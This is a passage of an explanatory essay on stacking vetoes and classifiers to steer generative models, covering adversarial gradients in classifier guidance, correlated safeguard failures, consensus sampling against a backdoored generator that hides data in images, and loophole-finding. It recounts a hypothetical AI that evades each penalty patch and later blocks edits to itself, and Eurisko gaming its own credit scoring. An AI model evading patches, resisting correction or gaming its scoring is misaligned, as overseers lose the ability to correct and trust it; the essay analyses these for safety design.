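The best-known argument for this comes from *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020). A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same arbitrary function of the image to every score can change the scores' gradients in any way while leaving the probabilities, and so the training loss, the same. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, took this to mean that ordinary training is insensitive to arbitrary changes in the gradients used for guidance.

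That goes too far, because guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, and the added function cancels out of that gradient just as it cancels out of the probability. However, Srinivas and Fleuret give an approximate version that does apply. Adding a small, fast ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but can change its slope by as much as $m\epsilon$ in every dimension. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the change in loss is negligible, while the slope along each pixel value is off by up to 10.

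They add that when a classifier labels an image with high confidence, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so even a little noise left over from training can dominate the gradient. A large guidance scale then multiplies the whole gradient, including the noise.

Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) generalized the ripple example in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*. They proved that, for almost any data in which the label is sometimes uncertain, there are classifiers for which the KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities shrinks to zero while the error in their gradients does not. Standard training reduces this divergence. In a 50-dimensional test, they multiplied the true probability by a ripple that became faster and shallower. The divergence fell from about $2 \times 10^{-3}$ to $2 \times 10^{-7}$, while the mean squared error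 of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With a ripple that became shallower more slowly, the divergence fell from about 0.02 to 0.002 while the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

The same paper proves that an accurate classifier also has accurate gradients if it is smooth enough. If its slope and curvature stay within the limits that hold for the true label probabilities, a divergence of $\varepsilon^2$ guarantees a squared gradient error of roughly $d\varepsilon$ or less, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter, and no better rate is possible in general. Adding noise to the data smooths the true label probabilities at every step of a diffusion model. But the theorem requires the learned classifier to be smooth as well, and Sahu and colleagues note that typical deep networks may not meet all of their conditions.

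Their bound on the error in the finished images also depends on the scale $s$. The part due to gradient errors is proportional to $s^2/P(y)^s$, where $P(y)$ is the share of the data that belongs to the class. For a class that makes up one image in a thousand, raising the scale from 2 to 3 makes that part 2,250 times as large. The bound is only an upper limit, and real errors may grow much more slowly.

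These theorems show that accurate classifiers can have useless gradients, but not that ordinary classifiers do. Dhariwal and Nichol's corgi images are evidence that an ordinary classifier's gradient carries real information about the class.

### A classifier trained to resist attacks

Kawar and colleagues tried to improve the classifier's gradient with adversarial training. They trained a classifier of Dhariwal and Nichol's design from scratch to predict the correct labels of noisy images that they had first attacked. Each attack took up to seven gradient steps, moved the image by a total distance of at most 0.5, and stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Because the attack follows the classifier's own gradient, a misleading gradient now affects the training loss.

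They generated 50,000 images at 128×128 pixels with each of three methods, all using a generator that takes the class label as an input:

| Metric | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The ordinary classifier already delivered 96% of the improvement in FID. The rise in precision and fall in recall were measured with each classifier at its best scale, 0.5 for the ordinary one and 1 for the adversarially trained one. When Kawar and colleagues compared the two at equal scales, the adversarially trained classifier did at least as well on both measures at every scale they tried. At a scale of 1, it had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and higher recall (0.56 against 0.53), so it did more than trade variety for realism.

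They also generated a pair of images for each of 200 classes, using the same starting noise but a different classifier for each image, and asked people which image was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the adversarially trained classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest expressed no preference. When the majority of those who chose a side decided each pair, the adversarially trained classifier won 61.5% of pairs and lost 31.5%.

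The survey is the stronger evidence because no classifier computed its result. It supports the view that vetoes that are harder to fool give better images, though the advantage is modest. The survey question combined realism with matching the description, so the answers don't show how often either classifier accepted an image of the wrong thing. The generator was also given the requested class, so it would probably have produced that class in most cases without any veto. Fooling the classifier should matter more when the classifier alone determines the class, as in Dhariwal and Nichol's first experiments.

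Zhang and colleagues sampled images of handwritten digits without a generator, using only a classifier's gradient and noise. The digit shapes were faint and indistinct with an ordinary classifier, but clear with an adversarially trained one. An ordinary classifier has thus learned something about what a digit looks like, but it also gives high scores to many images that are not digits.

Adversarial training also has limits. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over the 49,152 colour values of a 128×128 image, is about 0.002 per value, so the classifier was trained on changes too small to see. A guided sampler generates the whole image, which can differ from real images by much more.

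### The adversarial effect

Dinh, Liu and Xu (2023), in *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance*, call it the adversarial effect when guidance fails to produce the requested class even though the classifier is confident that it has. Their 64×64 ImageNet examples include supposed cats, leopards and tigers that the classifier scored between 0.73 and 0.96 despite badly malformed features, such as the unrecognizable face of one leopard.

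They distinguish this from a loss of variety, in which the classifier isn't fooled. When they asked for a Brittany spaniel, guidance kept producing front views of the dog's face, because the face best separates that breed from similar ones. The dogs looked like real Brittany spaniels, but most of the poses and backgrounds common in ordinary photographs of the breed had disappeared. Here the veto scores the images correctly, and the exponent favors those that are easy to classify.

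Dinh and colleagues trace both problems to the use of a single class's gradient. The classifier's probabilities add up to one, so pushing "leopard" up pushes "tiger" and "panther" down, along with features that all three animals share. The gradient for one class may also contain noise peculiar to that class, which the sampler can exploit in place of meaningful features. Their method, progressive guidance, replaces the single gradient with a weighted sum:

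$$\sum_i s_i \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x), \qquad \sum_i s_i = 1.$$

The weights depend on how similar the written descriptions of the classes are. When the requested class was leopard, the starting weights were about 0.0022 for leopard, 0.0016 for tiger and 0.0014 for panther, with the rest spread over the other classes. The method then shifts weight to the requested class, and leopard's weight reached 0.36 halfway through and 0.99 at the end. Early images had visible tiger features, and the final one was a recognizable leopard.

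The weighted sum $\sum_i s_i \log p(y_i \mid x)$ is highest when the classifier's probabilities equal the weights, so in the early steps an image that the classifier confidently labels "leopard" scores worse than one it classifies with less confidence. This removes the reward for extreme confidence while the sampler is settling the main shapes. In the last steps, when the noise is low enough for fine patterns to survive, the method is almost the same as ordinary guidance. All the gradients also come from one network, so the method does not combine separate defences. Dinh and colleagues report better image quality and more variety than with ordinary guidance.

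### Guidance without a separate classifier

Ho and Salimans responded to their own worry by removing the classifier. In classifier-free guidance, one diffusion model learns to remove noise both with and without the class label, because the designers hide the label from it at random during training, in some of their runs 10% or 20% of the time. To generate an image of class $c$, the sampler runs the model twice at each step and combines the two noise predictions:

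$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x, c) - w\,\epsilon(x).$$

The step exaggerates what the label adds to the prediction by an amount that depends on $w$. If both predictions were exact, this would be equivalent to guiding the labelled generator with an implicit classifier $p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)/p(x)$ raised to the power $w$. In practice the predictions come from an unconstrained neural network, and their difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier.

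On ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps, the scores moved as they do with a real classifier:

| Guidance strength $w$ | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

The best FID, 2.43, beat the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol had reached with a classifier. Ho and Salimans concluded that a sampler can improve these scores without following any classifier's gradient. Good scores therefore don't have to come from fooling the network that computes them. Classifier guidance may still have reached its scores that way, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

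The method still has the side effects of a large exponent. At $w = 4$, the Inception score was the highest in the sweep, but FID was about three times as bad as with no guidance. Strongly guided images were less varied and had saturated colours. Ho and Salimans acknowledge that the implicit classifier is not guaranteed to be accurate, because it is derived from an imperfect generator, and they rely on experiments to show that it works.

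For a designer who needs a veto, the larger drawback of classifier-free guidance is that the generator must have learned the condition during training. It could steer a molecule generator away from liver damage only if the training molecules carried labels for liver damage, and far fewer molecules have such labels than a generator needs. Kawar and colleagues defend separate classifiers on similar grounds, since a designer can add new classes without retraining the generator and ask for several classes in one image by adding their gradients.

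### Guidance by a reward model

Reward-guided sampling replaces the classifier's log-probability with a reward model's rating $r(x)$, so the gradient in each step becomes $w\nabla r(x)$.

This removes a limit that classifiers have. A probability cannot exceed one, so at a scale of 10 an image that already scores 0.5 can gain at most a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, by fooling the classifier further. If that makes the image 2,000 times less probable under the generator, the product falls. Many reward models have no maximum. With $w = 10$, every extra point of reward multiplies the product by about 22,000, and the gradient need not fade as the rating rises. The sampler then keeps pushing until the generator's own term stops it. (Choosing the best of several finished images from different starting noise uses the same ratings but no gradient.)

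Designers often guide a diffusion model with a network trained only on finished images. They cannot give this network a noisy image directly, so at each step they give it the model's current guess of the final image. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that this guidance is more sensitive to adversarial gradients than guidance with a classifier trained on noisy images. The paper also borrows a rule for choosing step sizes from research on adversarial attacks to make guidance converge faster.

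Training the classifier on noisy images helps because noise tends to erase the fine patterns that can change a clean image's label. Collins and colleagues describe this training as a form of adversarial training, which may partly explain why Dhariwal and Nichol could raise the guidance scale so far. Kawar and colleagues cite evidence that it makes the classifier's gradients easier for people to interpret, though less so than training on attacked images does.

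For networks not trained on noisy images, Collins and colleagues tried a precaution that takes less compute than such training. They averaged the classifier's raw scores over several transformed copies of the image and computed the gradient from that average, because rotating, cropping or shifting an image often destroys a fooling pattern. This made visible features of the target class more common. But in their early experiments, the sampler still did not find the natural-looking misclassified images they wanted. They suspect that the transformations remove many of the fooling images close to natural ones but not those farther away.

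## The case that each added veto helps

If two vetoes make mistakes independently, the chance that a bad output passes both is the product of their false acceptance rates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently and harm requires all of them to fail, harm occurs once in 10 billion cases. But if they always fail together, harm occurs 10% of the time, and the single safeguard would be the better choice.

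Engineers call this approach defence in depth. Dung and Mai prefer it to searching for one dependable technique because they know of no technique that is reliable enough alone. They note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly deploy safety-trained models with filters on their inputs and outputs, though attackers still often get through.

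### Multiplying the error rates

The yes-or-no veto in the earlier example passed 90 good outputs and 9 bad ones out of 1,000 draws. A second veto with the same rates and independent errors would pass 81 of those good outputs and, on average, 0.09 of the bad ones. The share of accepted outputs that are bad would fall from 9% to 0.11%.

The same arithmetic applies when doctors diagnose a disease only if two tests are both positive. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* shows that if the tests err independently, the chance of wrongly diagnosing a healthy person is the product of their false positive rates. Researchers commonly assume this independence, partly because manufacturers typically don't report how one test's results depend on another's.

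A shared failure is a bad output that passes both vetoes. If half of the bad outputs that pass the first veto also pass the second, 4.5 bad outputs survive, compared with 0.09 if the vetoes' errors were independent. About 5% of accepted outputs are then bad, and the second veto has reduced that share by a factor of less than two, compared with about 80 under independence.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate at which two safeguards fail on the same input:

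$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the separate failure rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures. In the example both rates are 0.01, and the correlation is about 0.49 when half the failures are shared. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failures 11 times as common as they would be if the failures were independent, so 1.2% of accepted outputs are bad.

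Safety engineers have long worried about this second term. Two barriers in a plant may depend on the same sensor, power supply or maintenance procedure, and *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) points out that even a small common cause can account for most joint failures when the barriers rarely fail separately. The usual measure is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures caused by events that also disable its partner. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) puts it at roughly 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment and uses 50% as a stressed scenario. With beta factors of 1% to 10%, the vetoes in this example would leave between 0.2% and 1.2% of accepted outputs bad, but learned vetoes may well share a larger fraction of their failures.

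Sharing weakens the argument for a second veto without defeating it. As Alotaibi and Ahmed observe, a second safeguard reduces the number of failures whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. However, a designer who keeps drawing until something passes cares about the ratio of bad to good among accepted outputs, and a second veto changes this ratio by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{second passes} \mid \text{bad, first passed})}{P(\text{second passes} \mid \text{good, first passed})}.$$

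The second veto in the example passes 90% of good outputs, so it improves the ratio if it stops more than 10% of the bad outputs that the first veto passed. If it passed all of them, it would raise the bad share from 9% to 10%, because it would discard only good outputs. An added veto therefore doesn't always help, but under rejection sampling the condition for it to help is weak.

### Two vetoes in a best-of-n search

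In the scored example, genuine outputs made up a tenth of the base distribution and scored 0.9, while one output in 10,000 fooled the veto and scored 0.999. Suppose the designer adds a second, weaker veto. One bad output in 1,000 fools it. Like the first, it gives 0.9 to genuine outputs, 0.999 to those that fool it and nearly zero to the rest.

An output that fools just one of the two vetoes now has a product near zero, so it scores below any genuine output, whose product is 0.81. Only an output that fools both, with a product of 0.998, can outscore a genuine one. If the errors are independent, such outputs make up one in 10 million of the base distribution, so the search needs about that many draws to expect one, up from 10,000 with one veto. If half of the outputs that fool the first veto also fool the second, the search needs only 20,000 draws.

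The table gives the chance that the winner is a fooling output:

| Draws ($n$) | One veto | Two vetoes, half of failures shared | Two vetoes, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 78% | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 100% | 100% | 63% |

If the second veto's errors are independent of the first's, it gives nearly complete protection to a designer who makes 10,000 draws, even though it is the less accurate of the two. If the two vetoes share half their failures, doubling the number of draws cancels the protection the second one adds. Neither result applies to gradient search, which doesn't depend on drawing a shared failure by chance.

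### The price in good outputs

Each of these yes-or-no vetoes wrongly rejects a tenth of good outputs. Ten of them with independent errors together pass $0.9^{10}$, or 35%.

The same trade-off appears in network security, where a system may raise an alarm if any one of several detectors does. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models such a system with $L$ independent layers, where layer $i$ detects an attack with probability $d_i$ and raises a false alarm with probability $f_i$:

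$$P(\text{missed attack}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L}(1-d_i), \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{L}(1-f_i).$$

Misses become rarer with each layer and false alarms more common. The paper notes that the gain in detection shrinks as layers accumulate, because a new layer can catch only what the earlier ones missed. The false alarms do not shrink at anything like the same rate, as the yes-or-no example shows when the designer adds vetoes with independent errors to the same 1,000 draws:

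| Veto added | Bad outputs removed | Good outputs lost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 891 | 10 |
| Second | 8.9 | 9 |
| Third | 0.09 | 8.1 |

The third veto rejects about 90 good outputs for every bad one it removes. That may still be worthwhile if the bad output is a drug that damages the liver and the good ones are candidates that a generator can replace in seconds. Even with all ten vetoes, the designer would need only about 29 draws per accepted output, compared with 10 for a single veto.

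Vetoes do more harm if they reject a particular kind of good output. Networks trained on past laboratory results could all give low scores to unfamiliar molecules, including the new drugs that the designer is looking for, and extra draws would not recover them. On the other hand, fewer good outputs are lost in total when the vetoes wrongly reject the same ones. If ten vetoes all rejected the same tenth of good outputs, the other 90% would still pass. Ideally, then, the vetoes would wrongly reject the same good outputs but wrongly accept different bad ones, which is hard to achieve with networks trained on similar data.

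### Chaining constraints

*Chaining the evil genie* (2022), an online essay by the pseudonymous writer titotal, makes a related case about goals given to a very capable AI. A common worry is that such a system would find a disastrous loophole in any goal, as a folk-tale genie does with a wish. The essay accepts that every constraint has loopholes but argues that they get harder to use as constraints accumulate. For any system there are tasks it can't do, so a designer can keep adding constraints until subjugating humanity is one of them.

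The suggested constraints are simple, such as a time limit, a bounded goal and a ban on causing deaths, and they support one another. If the AI must carry out its plan within a year, it cannot hide for decades while it gains power, and if it may not cause any deaths, it cannot release self-replicating machines that have no off switch. titotal challenges readers to find a loophole, guess which constraint would close it, find a way around that constraint too, and repeat. titotal concludes that adding constraints could still work if the final loophole is much harder to exploit than the first.

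This argument holds if added vetoes make even the easiest loophole too hard for the system to exploit. The vetoes' errors don't have to be independent, and the chance of failure doesn't have to reach zero. Similarly, a second veto protects a best-of-n search if finding a loophole then takes more draws than the searcher can make.

The commenter Lumpyproletariat objected that constraints from the same designers are correlated. Someone invading medieval France by a method its defenders had never imagined would bypass the archers, cavalry and walls together. Similarly, if a wall of red bricks has a 50% chance of being breached, adding a second wall of blue bricks does not reduce the chance to 25%. titotal replied that conquering medieval France in one second, including preparation, is nearly impossible by any method. He added that designers have an advantage over the French because they build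 the invader.

The reply answers the claim that no constraint can make the task hard enough. But it relies entirely on the one-second limit, so it is better evidence for one severe constraint than for a long chain. Another commenter, Chris Leong, took roughly this position and expected a few well-chosen constraints to work better than many.

Severe constraints also make an AI less useful. A third commenter, Mauricio, pointed out that an AI that considers only the next minute would be bad at the long-term planning people often want from a capable agent. Titotal answered that even loose limits, such as 100 years or a trillion paperclips, would greatly reduce what an AI could gain from taking over.

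*Chaining the evil genie* is mostly about choosing a safe goal. It acknowledges but sets aside the larger difficulty for learned vetoes, which is that the AI might not end up with the goal its designers chose. For example, if a time limit relies on a computer's clock, the AI could hack the clock to give itself unlimited time. A learned veto is as open to tampering as the clock. Titotal suggests protecting the clock with further constraints, but if those are also learned, each of them needs protecting too.

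### Agreement between models

A designer can also accept an output only if several models would produce it on their own. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had language models from different developers solve the same problems separately and treated their agreement as a sign that an answer was right. Such a panel has an advantage over a set of yes-or-no vetoes because it unanimously endorses a wrong answer only if all its members make the same mistake.

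Liu calls the chance of this the shared-error floor, since no measure of agreement can detect such errors. For $M$ models it is

$$\text{floor} = s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1,$$

where $a$ is the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, and $s$ is the chance that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. The long product is the chance that all the models are wrong. Take four models that are each right 80% of the time. With independent errors, all four are wrong on 0.16% of problems, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are all wrong on 7%. If $s$ is also 0.5, the floor is 0.01% in the first case and 0.44% in the second.

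On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, Liu found that the whole panel gave the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time. The figure was 3% for graduate-level science questions and 14% for a broad test with ten options per question, where wrong answers match more often. Unanimity from the same kind of panel is therefore strong evidence that an answer is correct in some subjects, but much weaker evidence in others.

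### Consensus sampling

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) compare the probabilities that a panel's models give an output, because long outputs such as images and programs almost never match exactly. They address harms that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a credit card number hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. A classifier that sees only the picture cannot veto it, but the model that hid the number gives that picture a much higher probability than safe models do.

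The designer supplies $k$ generators, chooses a number $s$ of them to rely on without knowing which ones are safe, and sets a maximum number of rounds $R$. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the generators at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ generators gives to $y$.
3. Release $y$ with probability $g(y)/f(y)$, where $g(y)$ is the average of the $s$ lowest of these probabilities and $f(y)$ is the average of all $k$.

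If no round releases anything, the algorithm abstains, meaning that it returns no output.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of releasing a bad output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest generators, where a generator's risk is its own chance of producing a bad output. The proof is short. A round draws $y$ with probability $f(y)$ and releases it with probability $g(y)/f(y)$, so the chance that a given round would release $y$ is exactly $g(y)$. Over $R$ rounds the chance is at most $R\,g(y)$. Adding this up over the set $U$ of all bad outputs gives

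$$q(U)\;\le\; R\sum_{y\in U} g(y)\;\le\; R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U),$$

where $q(U)$ is the chance that the algorithm releases something in $U$, and $S$ is any fixed group of $s$ generators. The second inequality holds because the $s$ lowest probabilities for an output cannot have a higher average than the probabilities from any particular $s$ generators. Taking $S$ to be the $s$ safest gives the theorem. The argument works for every possible set $U$, so nobody has to define what counts as a bad output.

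Each round releases an output with probability $Z=\sum_y g(y)$, so the algorithm abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. Adding rounds reduces abstentions but weakens the guarantee. According to another of the paper's theorems, no other method can improve on both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk.

$Z$ depends on how much the safe generators overlap. The overlap of two generators is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities they give. It is 1 for identical generators and 0 for generators with no outputs in common. With three generators, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$. Getting that below 10% takes $R = 22$ rounds, and the bound on risk is then 22 times the safe generators' average. That bound is very good if their average risk is one in a million, but if it is 5%, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees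 nothing.

The method's main weakness is low overlap between models. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even harmless language models overlapped very little. Small differences, such as a preference for one punctuation mark, can add up over a long text. They expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas, so the method may suit molecule design better than essay writing.

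A test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources. Two sources were ordinary samples from the same image model, and the third used that model to hide a made-up card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would release a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $s=2$ never released one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources overlapped perfectly. With only 30 prompts, the result is also consistent with a true failure rate as high as 12%.

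The guarantee also depends on the safe generators being safe on the given prompt. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models, while some prompts that defeat one model's safety training also defeat that of many others.

### What abstaining adds to a product

Consensus sampling with $s=1$ resembles a product, since any generator can veto an output by giving it zero probability. The two differ when the generators' distributions barely overlap. Suppose a safe generator gives a bad output a probability of 0.01 and spreads the rest over good outputs, while a corrupted generator gives the bad output a probability of 1. Their product is 0.01 for the bad output and zero for everything else, so after normalization it always yields the bad output. Consensus sampling with $s=1$ and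 $R=1$ releases the bad output 1% of the time and otherwise abstains.

In this example the protection comes entirely from abstaining. With unlimited rounds, consensus sampling would also release the bad output every time. If the designer left the product unscaled and treated the missing 99% as abstention, the product would release the bad output only 1% of the time too. But an unscaled product abstains far too often when nothing is wrong. If two identical honest generators each spread their probability evenly over 1,000 good outputs, the unscaled product releases an output only 0.1% of the time, while consensus sampling always releases one in the first round.

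When $s=1$, a corrupted generator can still do damage by forcing the algorithm to abstain, as it does here. With three generators and $s=2$, one corrupted generator cannot force the algorithm to abstain on its own if the other two overlap.

The factor $R$ in the theorem plays a role similar to $n$ in best-of-n search. The chance that $n$ draws from a generator include a bad output is at most $n$ times the generator's risk, so best-of-n with a safe generator has a similar bound no matter which veto picks the winner. Consensus sampling gives this kind of protection when the designer does not know which generators are safe. Both bounds limit how much selection can multiply a bad output's original probability, and neither depends on the veto being hard to fool.

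### An attempt to do without abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful and proposes a version that always answers. This version runs the same $R$ rounds but keeps a record of the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it shortlists up to $s$ of the rejected outputs with the highest chances of release. For each shortlisted output, it adds up the probabilities the generators assign to it, leaving out the $s$ lowest, and returns the output with the largest total.

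The bound on risk then gains a second term:

$$q(U)\le R\,\mu(U)+(1-Z)^R\rho(U).$$

Here $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe generators, and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the final step returns a bad output. The paper treats the second term as negligible because $(1-Z)^R$ shrinks as $R$ grows. But it shrinks quickly only if the generators overlap, and in that case the original algorithm rarely abstains anyway.

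Suppose two generators are safe and one is corrupted, the bad output has the same probabilities as before, and the safe generators share no good outputs. With $s=2$ and ten rounds, consensus sampling releases the bad output about 10% of the time and otherwise abstains. The new method returns the bad output 98% of the time, because it almost always appears among the ten draws and is the only candidate that more than one generator could have produced. If the two safe generators were identical, consensus sampling would abstain less than 0.1% of the time, and the final step would hardly matter.

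In the paper's experiments, the unsafe generators were simulated, and an answer counted as safe if it came from a safe generator. With unsafe generators in the minority, the share of runs that ended in a safe answer rose from 20% to 83%. Abstentions counted as failures, and the original algorithm abstained in 72% of runs. The share of runs that ended in an answer from an unsafe generator also rose, from about 8% to 17%, or from about 16% to 32% when the unsafe generators colluded.

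Among runs that produced an answer, the new method did better, with 83% of answers coming from safe generators compared with 72%. It is therefore the better choice when the designer needs an answer every time. But a designer who can discard a failed request and try another prompt, as in most molecule design, would get half as many unsafe answers per request from the version that abstains.

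## The case that an added veto moves the exploit

Adding vetoes makes the outputs that fool all of them rarer. On the opposing view, strong optimization pressure still produces about as many bad outputs as before, because the pressure remains after a veto blocks one exploit and the search moves on to another.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital. Suppose a system ranks option X highest and its designers add a penalty that covers X. The next-best option may be the one most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty, because options similar to X often score well for the same reason X did.

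The entry imagines programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable it can consider more options, and the programmers answer each bad plan with a penalty:

| The AI plans to | The programmers penalize |
|---|---|
| give people heroin | the AI giving people heroin |
| give them cocaine instead | the AI giving people any drug on a list of prohibited ones |
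| invent a drug that is not on the list | the AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| build a separate machine to give out heroin | any machine forcing heroin on people |
| pay humans to give out heroin | anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will, except in the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

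After the last patch, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and the patch seems to have worked. Later the AI becomes capable enough to prevent further edits, and notices that it could alter human brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

Each penalty the entry specifies is 100 units of utility. If we write the AI's score as $e^{U}$, where $U$ is its utility, such a penalty multiplies the score of a forbidden plan by $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. Each penalty is therefore a nearly absolute veto that works as written, but it fails because it covers less than the programmers meant. Good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the patch was enough, since the AI may not have thought of the next option yet.

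titotal, who argued for chaining constraints together, expected each loophole to be harder to use than the one before. In Yudkowsky's story the next plan is about as easy as the last, and only the AI's limited knowledge delays it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly a given search runs out of cheap exploits.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on three conditions. The system must search, so that when one option is blocked it can find another that meets the same criterion. The domain must be too rich for the designers to describe every neighbour of the blocked option. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that they could forbid the centre square and check that no other square does almost the same job. Finally, the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Chess doesn't meet this condition. Nobody can list all the good moves, but a program can recognize checkmate exactly,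 so nobody has to keep patching the definition of a win.

Drug design seems to meet all three conditions. "Poisonous" is a single word, but as the entry points out, the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated shape.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied below the entry that a system built to maximize one thing, with an ad hoc penalty to rule out bad solutions, "looks totally doomed". He took this as an argument against giving AI systems explicitly defined goals at all, and expected reasonable people would mostly not build such systems. People do build systems that multiply a generator by a growing list of vetoes, which is fairly close to the design he rejects.

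Yudkowsky recommends that an AI choose from approved kinds of strategy, rather than from all conceivable strategies except those on a banned list. Keeping a base distribution in the product partly achieves this, because it favours outputs that resemble known examples.

### Learning from patches

Perhaps the AI could learn what the patches have in common. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, and after each accident its owners add a rule against breaking vases of that color. A child would have understood after the first accident not to break any vase. A robot that looked for the general rule behind its patches might infer it after the third, and with enough varied patches it might work out restrictions that nobody had written down.

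This works best when the rule people want is also the simplest one that fits the patches. "Break no vases" is simpler than a list of the colours of vases not to break. But if people reward a robot by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that the goal is to get the button pressed. A robot might also learn to avoid patches by manipulating the people who write them.

The liver network in the earlier example is already a veto that generalizes from examples, in its case past laboratory results. Learning from patches replaces a written rule that is too narrow with a learned rule whose errors nobody has located. This is often worthwhile, because a network trained on many toxic molecules will reject many others that no list contains. However, Yudkowsky doubted that any set of examples people chose would cover all the ways an option can be bad, so he expected the problem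 to return whenever the AI's range of options grew.

### Eurisko's wargame fleets

An early real case comes from a 1981 tournament in the science-fiction wargame Traveller, in which players designed fleets under a long set of published rules. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes how his program of that name designed the winning fleet of 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons, but one was so small and agile that no ordinary enemy ship could hit it. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs.

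The organizers then changed the rules to prohibit repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. For 1982 Eurisko designed a fleet of mostly very fast ships with no armour, and the opponent in the final resigned without firing a shot.

Lenat gives more examples in a companion paper. The rules required each fleet to keep some tonnage behind the lines as fuel tenders. Eurisko used heavily armed warships for this, so damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones. The organizers made the swap slower, but according to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. One of the new loopholes was for a damaged ship to sink itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

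A draft of the rule changes supports part of this account. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, proposed eliminating repairs and giving every shot some chance of hitting ships that had been "impossible to hit". But Housman also complained about games that ran for over 400 turns without a result and about players using robot pilots to get around a limit on pilots. Human players were finding loopholes too, so Eurisko was probably not the only reason for the new rules.

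The case is weaker evidence for a *nearest* unblocked strategy. The 1982 fleet was fast and unarmoured, nearly the opposite of the slow, armoured 1981 fleet. Eurisko reused a general rule it had formed from simulated battles, which was to choose designs that are nearly but not quite extreme. Lenat also took part in the search. He reviewed the program's work every 12 hours or so, removed heuristics that looked wrong, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win.

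Eurisko also exploited Lenat's own scoring. The program rated each heuristic by how much that heuristic had contributed, and one newly created heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard he added. In the end, he put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

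### Two vetoes with an exponent

In the happiness story, the pressure comes from the goal, and the penalties only block. Graded vetoes also add pressure. In the earlier scored example, genuine outputs score 0.9 and fooling outputs score 0.999. With one veto, the ratio of fooling to genuine outputs was $0.001 \times 1.11^{w}$, which reached one to one when the exponent $w$ was about 66.

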